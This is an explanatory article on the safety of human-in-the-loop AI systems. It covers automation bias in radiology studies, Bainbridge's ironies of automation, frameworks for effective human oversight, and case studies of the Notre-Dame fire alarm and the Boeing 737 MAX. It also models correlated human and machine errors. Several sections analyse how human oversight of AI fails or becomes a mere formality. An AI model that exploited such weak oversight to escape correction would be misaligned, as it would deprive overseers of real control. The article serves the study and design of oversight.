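# Human-in-the-Loop Systems as a Safety Problem: Failures of the Machine, the Operator and the Two Together

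## What a human-in-the-loop system is and why its safety must be judged separately

In a human-in-the-loop system, an AI system and a human operator together produce a decision or an action. The operator may be a clinician reading scans with software, a driver whose car steers itself on the motorway, an air traffic controller, or a programmer who approves the commands of a coding agent (an AI program that carries out programming work in many steps). People work differently when a machine works beside them, so neither the machine's test results nor the operator's own record is enough to establish how safe the two are together, even though companies and regulators often present the operator as the safeguard against the machine's mistakes.

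In breast screening, for example, a radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The AI tool outlines regions that might be cancer and gives each a score. In a pilot experiment published in July 2026, Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham studied what happens when the tool is wrong (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). The ten readers came from the British NHS screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*, the group's abstract). They read the cases unaided, then again with the tool six weeks later.

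Of the 60 cases in the analysis, 40 were cancers, and the tool missed 14 of them, which is a failure of the machine. The test set contained too high a proportion of cancers to show how often the tool would miss them in ordinary screening. On those 14 cancers, readers working alone had a median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader catches) of 71%, so a typical reader missed nearly three in ten through human error alone. With the tool on the screen, median sensitivity on the same cancers fell to 39%. These extra misses are a third kind of failure, in which the person is wrong because of the machine, and testing the tool and the readers separately would not have revealed them. The eye-tracking data fit this account, since readers fixated slightly less often, and for slightly less time, on cases where the tool had missed the cancer.

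The tool's errors did not always do harm. Readers cleared 39% of the healthy cases that it wrongly flagged, compared with 21% when they worked unaided. The study had only ten readers, who always did the unaided round first, so its figures for both effects are imprecise.

Machines and people each fail in routine work too. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, software that looked for nodules in 990 chest scans had a false-negative rate of 14%, though it missed none of the cancers that doctors went on to treat. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes the mammogram of a 44-year-old woman that a radiologist read as normal on a particularly busy day; software later marked a suspicious area in it. A hospital can count failures like these by checking the software and the radiologist separately, but to count failures of the two together it has to observe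 them working together.

### Three roles for the operator

The phrase "human in the loop" covers jobs that have little in common. A radiologist who decides each case with a machine's advice in view is an advised decision-maker. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot is a standby operator, who watches a machine that acts by itself and must take over when it fails. A programmer who confirms or refuses a coding agent's command to delete files is an approver. One can quickly tell these roles apart by asking what happens if the operator does nothing.

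| Role | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised decision-maker | Decides each case with the machine's advice in view | Nobody decides the case | In the loop |
| Standby operator | Watches a machine that acts by itself, and takes over when it fails | The machine carries on | On the loop |
| Approver | Accepts or refuses an action before it happens | The action waits | In the loop |

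"Out of the loop" usually means that the machine acts and no person can affect the individual case. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that automation researchers in the 1990s used the term in an older sense, for operators who had lost track of what the system was doing. A driver who is formally "on the loop" can therefore be out of the loop in this older sense.

Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the loop metaphor. It comes from control engineering, where a machine senses, acts and senses again, and a person can be part of that circuit. A system that sorts loan applications or scans has no such feedback, and they argue that calling it a loop lets vendors imply oversight without saying what the person does. They call this humanwashing, after greenwashing. The phrase "human in the loop" is probably too established to replace, but they propose good questions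 to ask instead. They ask whether the machine makes its suggestion before or after the person has formed a view, and whether it waits for consent or acts unless someone stops it.

### How people rely on machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can occur even when the machine is helpful overall. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, once alone and once with AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but the automation bias rate, which counted correct judgments that the experts gave up for wrong advice, was 7%.

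In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe two kinds of error that the bias causes. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when the mammogram readers missed cancers the tool had not marked. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives a clear example from brain scans on which software had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the marks and only 7 of 30 with them, while very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Commission errors can also happen without AI or time pressure. Kahn and colleagues include the case of the UK Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters based on data from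 a faulty accounting system.

Complacency is close to automation bias, and writers do not always distinguish the two. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) treats complacency as a general expectation that the technology will work, held without knowing whether it will, and automation bias as relying on the technology without checking. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, described an example of complacency in an email that Kahn and colleagues quote. After trying Autopilot, he wrote that he had driven past his exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls".

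Even an operator who distrusts the machine cannot watch it indefinitely. Vigilance, the ability to keep looking out for something rare, declines during long monitoring no matter how motivated the operator is. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* notes that this is why air traffic controllers work short shifts.

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The standard example of losing it is Air France flight 447. A minor failure disconnected the autopilot in mid-flight, and the pilots, who rarely flew by hand at that stage, had to take over at once. Their confusion is evident throughout the cockpit recording, according to Human Factors 101. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

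Operators can also trust a machine too little. This is called under-reliance, or disuse, and it means ignoring the machine when it is right. Sometimes the machine's behaviour contributes to the problem. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) examines a tool that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. If small changes in the input keep changing the recommended order, the controller may stop using the tool, even when it is correct. Under-reliance makes automation bias harder to correct, because an operator who has learned to doubt everything will reject good advice along with bad.

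### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Most of these ideas come together in *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper about chemical plants and flight decks. In it, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can enlarge the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define an irony in this sense as a solution that increases a problem rather than reducing it.

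Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The easy parts of the job are gone, and the operator's main remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

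People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm is therefore needed for the basic monitoring, and someone must then notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

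A harder problem than attention is that the operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The plant installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than a person, faster and with more factors taken into account. But if human judgment was too weak for the task, it is a poor standard for accepting or rejecting the computer's answer. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. She had in mind computers that followed explicit rules, and modern AI models seldom have even a rule to check against, so the problem has, if anything, grown.

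Taking over from the automation is also difficult. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated process may handle it like a beginner, overcorrecting until the process swings back and forth around its target. Unused knowledge also becomes slow to recall. The operator lacks a current picture of the plant, too. Bainbridge noted that under manual control, operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An emergency leaves no time for this. Because something unusual is wrong in an emergency, the operator needs above-average skill despite having had less practice than most.

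An automated plant at first depends on skills its operators learned under manual control, but later generations of operators never acquire those skills. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever have to intervene.

Bainbridge still saw a role for automation in plants. She wanted the system to shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or else practise on a simulator. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

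The paper bases its argument on other people's experiments and is mostly about standby operators, so it is less clear how much of it applies to the other roles. A radiologist who reads every scan, for example, has plenty to look at. Skill loss does seem to affect advised decision-makers, though the evidence here is a single study. In it, clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who cite the study in the *International AI Safety Report*, call for more research.

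### The case for a second check

An obvious objection is that adding a human check can only help. Even a bored, rusty and overly trusting operator who catches one machine error in ten reduces the number of errors. On this view, an operator who catches none leaves the machine's output unchanged and adds only the cost of a salary.

The reply is stronger because people and machines make different mistakes. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, three AI models found more suspected lung cancers than the human first readers did, but raised between 0.065 and 0.147 false alarms per examination, against 0.002 for the humans. A person who could reject the false alarms and keep the extra cancers would do better than either alone. Human-AI pairs can do very well in large screening programmes. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a German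 study of 463,094 women, in which radiologists with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screens, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back no more women. Danish and Swedish programmes also found more cancers.

These programmes, however, compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. They are good evidence for adding a machine to a person, but testing the claim that any human is better than none requires comparing the pair with the machine alone.

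For that claim to hold, the operator must catch errors while actually using the machine. Performance in a separate test is a poor guide to this. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists chest X-rays with results from a sham AI program, set to be wrong on chosen cases. When the radiologists read alone, they missed 2.7% of the cancers that the program labelled normal. When they saw the false "normal" results, they missed between 21% and 33%, depending on how the researchers presented the results. These figures come from only four X-rays and five radiologists, so the exact multiple means little. Still, the radiologists' miss rate when reading alone was a very poor predictor of their miss rate when they saw the program's false results.

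The operator must also leave most of the machine's right answers alone. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the operator corrects, and the wrong-override rate is the share of right outputs that the operator replaces with wrong ones. When the machine is nearly always right, even a low wrong-override rate can add more errors than a good catch rate removes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were better at overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from AI than when it came from a colleague, but they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

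Safety also depends on whether the machine and the operator make errors on the same cases. Software and radiologist may both miss a faint tumour, and a second look then adds little. Automation bias increases this overlap because the operator looks least carefully where the machine has raised no alarm. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes machine and operator as two attention gates in series whose gaps compound. A joint failure occurs when the machine is wrong and the operator does not correct it, and multiplying two separately measured error rates can badly underestimate how often this happens.

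Finally, the operator's presence must not weaken the other safeguards. Ben Green, whom Wilson and colleagues cite, argues that policies requiring human oversight have let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the harm. If a hospital buys a worse tool because a radiologist will check it, it should be compared with the better tool the hospital would otherwise have bought.

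### What counts as successful oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law require it. The definition does not assume that oversight works. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, so someone who approves every output and prevents no harm is not overseeing the system effectively.

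They distinguish three kinds of success, each more demanding than the one before. Handover means that a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, with enough situation awareness to do so safely. Error detection means spotting inadequate output and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means that the person intervenes on wrong outputs and trusts right ones well enough for the pair to outperform either alone. A standby driver needs to manage only the handover. People usually hope for synergy when they give a doctor an AI tool, but few check whether the doctor and the tool achieve it.

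The operator and the overseer can be different people. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. The radiologist who uses the tool is the operator. The overseers are a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and safety officers who watch for drift in the tool's performance. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of human control, which arises when an organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

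The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce under Yoshua Bengio's lead, calls human oversight and overrides essential in some safety-critical applications. Bengio and colleagues say it is important for AI agents to work with people where wrong decisions can do great harm, as in finance, healthcare or policing. But they also say that keeping a human in the loop is often impractical. Some decisions must be made too quickly, or are too numerous, as in a chat service with millions of users. Human bias and error can also compound the machine's, and operators tend to trust the system more than they should. These positions are compatible, because an application can be too dangerous to run without a human override even if the person responsible for the override is unlikely to use it in time.

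## Listing the ways the machine, the operator and their connection can fail

To list a system's possible failures, a designer should first draw a diagram of what the machine and the operator each do, what information passes between them, and who has the authority to decide at each step. The designer then marks every point where the operator's answer could change the outcome, and asks of each one how the information could mislead the operator, how the operator could misjudge it, and what might stop the answer from taking effect.

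Engineers at the company Synoptix describe a version of this in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, meant for use before anyone builds the system. It has five steps:

1. Draw the activity in parallel lanes, one for the human and one for the machine. Each lane contains its own cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and the two cycles may run at very different speeds.
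2. Find every arrow that crosses from one lane to the other.
3. Go through a general list of failures for each of these arrows.
4. Reword each failure for the application.
5. Trace it back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list has two parts. The first concerns the user's intent and covers people who use the output in ways the designer did not plan, or who stop using it. The second concerns the machine's behaviour, including whether the same input always gives the same answer, whether a small change in the input can flip the answer, whether the machine reports its confidence, and how well it handles cases at the edge of what it was built for.

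The engineers' example is the landing-order tool for air traffic controllers. In this case, the general failure "output is not understandable in time" means that a busy controller cannot follow a recommendation quickly enough. The engineers trace this failure forward to its possible effects: controllers may stop using the tool, or make the opposite error of accepting its advice without understanding it. They also trace it back to its possible causes, which are unusual input data or an unstable recommendation. The tool is invented, but the example was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency.

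### How much the operator can change

Some marks on such a drawing will be misleading, because a system can ask the operator questions whose answers don't affect the result. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) take a test for such questions from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute in principle.

The test uses the idea of an oracle machine, an ordinary program that can pause, send a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. In a human-in-the-loop system, the operator is the oracle. The developer decides when the program queries the operator and what it does with each possible answer, but does not know what the operator will say. If the developer knew, the program could supply the answer itself. The model allows for an operator who is inconsistent, tired or wrong.

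Chiodo and colleagues sort systems by the number of "real queries" they make to the operator, and suggest which failures each setup is especially prone to. They illustrate the setups with a route planner for a driver. A question is a real query only if the operator's answer changes which results are still possible. A question whose answer the program ignores does not count, and neither does a chance to stop the program.

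| Setup | Real queries | Route planner | Failures it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the operator can only stop the machine | Offers one route, which the driver takes or ignores | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage or authority to stop the machine |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Offers several routes, and the driver picks one | Unclear or incomplete output, too little time, a biased judgment with no backup check |
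| Involved interaction | Several, with no fixed limit | Asks about timing, luggage and companions, and may end up suggesting the train | Unclear roles, fatigue, biases that build up, a machine that adapts to its user in unintended ways |

In mathematical terms, a machine under trivial monitoring computes its result without the human. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the machine turns the whole problem into one question whose answer is the final output. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the machine can ask any number of questions, each depending on earlier answers if needed. With the same oracle, Turing reductions can solve more problems than many-one reductions. Chiodo and colleagues therefore recommend involved interaction where possible, although they note that it makes responsibility harder to assign.

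That argument establishes what a human and a machine could achieve together in principle, but it is little help in predicting how often a tired person will make a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues themselves illustrate this gap with a route planner that could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with a single list of every combination of answers. The computation would be much the same, but the list would have more than a million entries, too many for any driver to use.

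The scheme's categories also differ from the operator roles. An advised decision-maker, such as a radiologist, performs an endpoint action. An approver comes under trivial monitoring, even if refusing a command would save a company's database. Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a machine can be crucial to safety, so "trivial" describes the operator's part in the computation, not the importance of the job. They also apply the label to a self-driving car with a safety driver, but it fits less well there because someone still has to drive after the software in a moving car is stopped.

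A setup can also change in use without anyone redesigning it. A loan officer who receives a credit score and makes the final decision performs an endpoint action. But if the officer approves every application above a fixed score, the decision is in effect fully automated. The drawing should therefore show what operators do in practice as well as their formal role.

### Five categories of failure

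Chiodo and colleagues also sort failures into five categories, which they developed from ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022. The developers they met understood technical failures well but tended to call all other failures human error, and therefore not their responsibility. Four of the five categories cover these other failures.

The first category is machine failure, such as the mammography tool missing cancers. The second is workflow failure, where the organisation gives people too little time, power or support, or lets one mistake do too much damage. For example, if a company encrypts every client's data with the same key, an employee who loses that key can lock all the clients out.

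Interface failures happen where information passes between machine and human. Chiodo and colleagues cite a trial in which pharmacists had a substantially higher mental load when AI assistance was on, because they had more on the screen to take in. Human failures include fatigue, stress and bias. In one study they cite, people were more willing to follow an algorithm's advice when it matched their stereotypes about the person concerned. The last category, outside pressure, includes unreasonable laws, tight budgets and a poor safety culture. The start-ups gave the example of the contract that settles whether the software supplier or its business customer is liable for harm.

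One event can belong to several categories. In April 2025, two men carried guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground past an AI security scanner. The scanner flagged both men, but the guards responsible for the second check did not use a metal-detecting wand on them, and the first explanation was human error. But the scanner may also have raised many false alarms, and the guards had to deal with a crowd arriving for a match. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the guards may have been tired and may have stopped trusting the scanner's alarms. Replacing the guards would not fix the false alarms or the queue.

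### What the operator needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the operator instead. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power means that the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work gives the person only a "pseudo-option". An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one.
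- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the risk, and about the available actions, to choose a suitable one. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is severely short of sleep may lack it. So may a person whose job of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must pick the strongest candidates and also correct the software's unfairness may find that the two duties conflict.

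These conditions are a useful checklist for each marked point on the drawing, because the check fails if any one of them is missing. They also help reveal side effects of well-meant rules. For instance, making operators accountable can keep them attentive, but Sterz and colleagues warn that an operator who must file a report after every override may let a known error through.

Some of the conditions are easier to design for than others. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that designers may be unable to keep out people with bad intentions, but can make the work more motivating. Sterz and colleagues consider the first three conditions sufficient for moral responsibility. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) fits this account. Participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than those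 who had a meaningful choice.

### Failures that exist only because an operator is present

For each failure on the list, the designer should ask whether it would remain if nobody were in the loop. A faulty sensor or a missed tumour would remain. An operator may catch such failures, which is the main reason for having one. Other failures would disappear without the operator, so they are a drawback of adding one.

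A late alert is a failure of the connection between machine and operator, because it matters only if a human has to act on it. Uber's test car, for example, warned its driver 0.2 seconds before hitting a pedestrian in 2018. Unclear authority is another such failure. Two people may each think the other is entitled to stop the machine, or a junior employee may have the right to stop it on paper but not dare to. In mode confusion, the operator thinks the machine is in one state when it is in another, as when a driver might believe the car is steering itself after that function has switched off.

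The hardest failure to spot is probably what Chiodo and colleagues call a "two-way deferral of responsibility". The operator relaxes because the machine is good, while the designer accepts a weaker machine because an operator will check it. Reviewing the machine and the operator separately will not reveal the problem.

### The misread alarm at Notre-Dame

The fire alarm at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris was fairly simple, but its failure involved the machine, the people and the connection between them. At 6:18 pm on 15 April 2019, a security employee watching a panel saw a red warning light come on and radioed a church guard, who went to check the wrong building and found nothing. Nobody called the fire brigade until 6:48, according to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald republished. By then the fire in the cathedral's attic was out of control.

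The detector had found the smoke, so "technical fault" is a poor description. The trouble began with the message on the panel, which opened with "Attic Nave Sacristy", the name of one of four zones in the complex. The code ZDA-110-3-15-1 followed, identifying one of more than 160 detectors and manual alarms. Only the last words indicated the attic of the cathedral itself.

The newspaper's reconstruction shows that the alert did specify where the fire was, but in a form that few people could have read under pressure. Chiodo and colleagues, who use the fire as a case study, write that the alert did not specify the location. A designer who believed this would try to fix the alert by adding information to a message that already had too much.

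"Human error" is not much better. The employee was three days into the job and working the second half of a double shift because his replacement had not turned up. It is also unclear who made the error. The employee's company insists that he reported the location correctly, while church officials say that staff with radios heard only "Attic Nave Sacristy".

The workflow would have caused a delay even if everyone had understood the message. A guard had to confirm the fire in person before anyone called the brigade, and the climb to the attic took six minutes, according to Chiodo and colleagues. The response plan underestimated how fast a fire would spread there. Outside pressures also shaped the plan. Chiodo and colleagues write that French fire alarms never call the brigade automatically, to avoid false call-outs. *Notre Dame*, an article on the Building Conservation website, reports that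 officials decided against sprinklers because they thought the wiring would endanger the timber. Sprinklers might have put out the fire without anyone having to read the panel.

If the alarm had gone straight to the fire brigade, confusion inside the cathedral would have mattered much less. The human check created the delay, but it was there to filter out false alarms. A designer has to weigh the false alarms a check prevents against the time it takes to confirm a real one.

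### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, crashed and killed all 346 people on board. The aircraft had a new automatic function called MCAS, which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. In both accidents a sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

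The crash was partly due to a technical fault. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the Ethiopian investigators named the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause and the system's reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor. But Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not, and its safety assessment relied on the pilots to correct the problem.

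The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how this happened in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and counter it. The rating determined which safety requirements the equipment had to meet, so those requirements depended on an assumption about pilots.

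Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controls, and observed how the pilots responded, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor that would have caused the movement. In the real flights, the same fault also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first, which the simulator pilots never had to do. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had expected crews to deal correctly with a malfunction within three seconds, although the crews did not know the system existed.

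The Lion Air flight also involved something close to mode confusion. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps (movable panels on the wings) fully retracted. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS trimmed the aircraft nose-down more than 20 times. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS had no reason to connect the trimming with the flaps.

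The best evidence for blaming the pilots is that a different crew had landed the same aircraft safely on its previous flight, despite the same sensor fault. That crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, restored it, saw the problem return, and cut it again for the rest of the flight. However, the maintenance log did not mention the continuous shaking of the control column or the emergency checklist the crew had used, so the next crew took over an aircraft with the same fault and without that information. Investigators counted this omission among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*.

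The Ethiopian Airlines crew had more information. The NTSB says Boeing had sent details of MCAS to every airline flying the 737 MAX four months before the crash. The flight data suggest that the crew followed the right procedure and cut the power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the power was apparently back on, and MCAS acted again.

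According to Flightradar24, American and French investigators accepted the Ethiopian findings on the role of MCAS but objected that the final report did not discuss human factors and the crew's actions. In a comparable dispute inside a hospital or a software company, each side would probably be right about part of the chain. Calling the cause a "technical fault" leaves out the assumption that the pilots would respond correctly, and calling it "pilot error" leaves out who made that assumption and how poorly they tested it. Regulators also contributed. The NTSB found that guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allowed manufacturers to assume a correct response without clearly instructing them to consider several alerts at once.

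### When the record shows a check that did not happen

At Notre-Dame and in the two aircraft, the failure of the human safeguard soon became obvious. In an office or a hospital, the failure may leave no trace except a record that someone reviewed the case. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for an arrangement in which a person officially supervises the system but in practice cannot judge independently. The reviewer may lack the time, expertise, evidence or authority to disagree, and gradually comes to just confirm the system's output.

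They argue that a record of human review is weak evidence that the organisation could have detected or stopped an error. A high rate of unchanged approvals does not settle the matter either, because the log would be the same whether the machine was excellent or the reviewers had stopped looking.

Kasneci and Kasneci therefore want organisations to test reviewers' power directly. They suggest setting a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, giving reviewers the original evidence, checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes, and measuring how many planted errors they find. Most of these tests correspond closely to the conditions of Sterz and colleagues. The right to see the evidence matches epistemic access, and a record of changed outcomes matches causal power. Intentions are harder to test this way, although a reviewer may fail solely because a manager discourages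 overrides.

### What a list of failures leaves out

None of these lists shows how often the failures on it happen or which ones tend to occur together. Chiodo and colleagues drew theirs from conversations with start-ups and from the literature, not from a count of incidents. Kasneci and Kasneci state that they do not estimate how common fictional oversight is. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much knowledge or power is enough in a given setting.

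It is also easy to fit an accident to a list afterwards. The five categories are so broad that almost any accident would fit them, so their neat fit to the Notre-Dame fire is no evidence that the list would have helped anyone predict it. The Synoptix method has an advantage because engineers apply it before the system exists. However, its published example is invented, and the final step of tracing causes and effects has no fixed procedure, so the result depends a good deal on who does the analysis.

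Boeing's engineers had listed the crucial failure, that MCAS might activate when it wasn't needed, but they misjudged how pilots would respond. They had little help in making that judgment. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, found no available method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. By 2019 the NTSB thought better methods probably existed, but certification did not require manufacturers to use them.

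## Calculating how often the machine and the operator fail together

Multiplying a machine's error rate by an operator's gives the rate at which they fail together only if their errors are independent. If a researcher overlooks 20% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI assistant independently overlooks 30%, both overlook 6% of them. Together they catch 94%, compared with 80% for the researcher alone.

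Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses these figures to defend imperfect AI assistants. The developers of LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards, had concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because they did not exceed 70% accuracy. Radpour argues that they should be judged instead by how often the person and the machine miss the same hazard. On this reasoning, the same assistant would help a tired researcher on a night shift even more, cutting the share of hazards missed from 50% to 15%.

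Radpour is right that we cannot judge from a machine's score alone whether a laboratory is safer with it. But the 6% is correct only if the errors are independent, that is, if the machine is no more likely to miss a hazard the researcher has missed than any other. Radpour expects this to be roughly true, since a language model does not get tired or grow used to danger. However, the calculations leave out the situation Radpour acknowledges is the most dangerous, in which people defer to wrong output and the errors become correlated.

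### How correlation changes the result

Call the human's error rate h, the machine's error rate m, and the correlation between their errors ρ. The correlation is zero if the errors are independent and positive if they tend to fall on the same cases. Then:

P(both wrong) = h × m + ρ × √(h × (1 − h) × m × (1 − m))

With h = 0.2 and m = 0.3, the square root is about 0.18, so each 0.1 of correlation adds about 1.8 percentage points.

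| Correlation between the errors | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.25 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.76 (the highest possible here) | 20% |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore increases the rate of joint failure as much as replacing the rested researcher with the tired one. At the highest possible correlation, the assistant catches nothing that the researcher missed.

Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together once in 100 million if their errors were independent. With a correlation of only 0.01, they fail together about once in a million. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) point out in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that, with such a correlation, adding the second system can cut the failure rate only about a hundredfold, however reliable each system is. They trained pairs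 of neural networks to recognise images and found correlations of about 0.6, even when the networks differed in training data and design. They also calculated that proving a correlation is low enough takes about as much test data as testing the combined system directly.

Those were pairs of machines, and a person and a machine may well differ more than two machines do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written software, makes this case. It acknowledges that people also share blind spots. In a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, teams who wrote the same program separately made correlated mistakes. But a human reviewer and an AI model learn in different ways from different material. For instance, images altered to fool a classifier influence people only when they have very little time to look, and even then much less than they influence the classifier.

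This is a good reason to expect a human check to help somewhat, but it does not show how much. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) review experiments with conventional software, where adding a second, different program typically made failure ten to a hundred times less likely. This gain is large, but usually well below what it would be if the programs failed independently. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that designers never assume independence, and that they estimate the correlation from data where they can.

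### Why errors fall on the same cases

Errors can be correlated even if the person and the machine never see each other's answers, because some cases are hard for both. In an invented example, half of the hazards are easy and half are hard. The researcher misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, an average of 20%. The assistant misses 5% and 55%, an average of 30%. If their errors are independent within each half, both miss 0.25% of the easy hazards and about 19% of the hard ones, or nearly 10% overall. If their errors were independent across all hazards, both would miss only 6%.

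The other cause is the operator's reliance on the machine, which many mathematical models of human-AI teams leave out. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), for example, gives conditions for a successful team that assume neither side can see the other's output when forming a judgment. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes independent errors as a common assumption in this research. This assumption is most plausible on easy cases, where human mistakes are rare and look random, and it can fail badly where both sides struggle with the same kind of image or the same group of patients.

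Operators, like analysts, can wrongly treat the machine's judgement as independent of their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for treating the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when both opinions rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a radiologist who suspects a tumour because of a faint shadow might become much more confident after seeing that the software has marked it too. If the software was responding to the same shadow, the radiologist has counted one piece of evidence twice.

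### A model that does not assume independence

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives a better calculation for breast-screening readers who use software that marks suspicious features. The calculation covers only women who have cancer, so every failure is a missed cancer.

In the first model, the reader and the software search the image separately. If either notices the relevant feature, the reader examines it and decides. This model would be convenient because hospitals already have plenty of data on how readers perform alone. But it works only if the software doesn't change how the reader searches and judges, and nobody can be sure of that. Readers are supposed to examine the image before looking at the software's marks, but they may do both at once. Noticing a feature and judging it may also not be separate mental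 steps, in which case an experimenter cannot measure them separately.

Their second model avoids these problems. On any given cancer, the machine is either right or wrong. The reader makes the final decision, so the system fails exactly when the reader fails. Adding up the two possibilities gives:

P(system fails) = P(human fails | machine right) × P(machine right) + P(human fails | machine wrong) × P(machine wrong)

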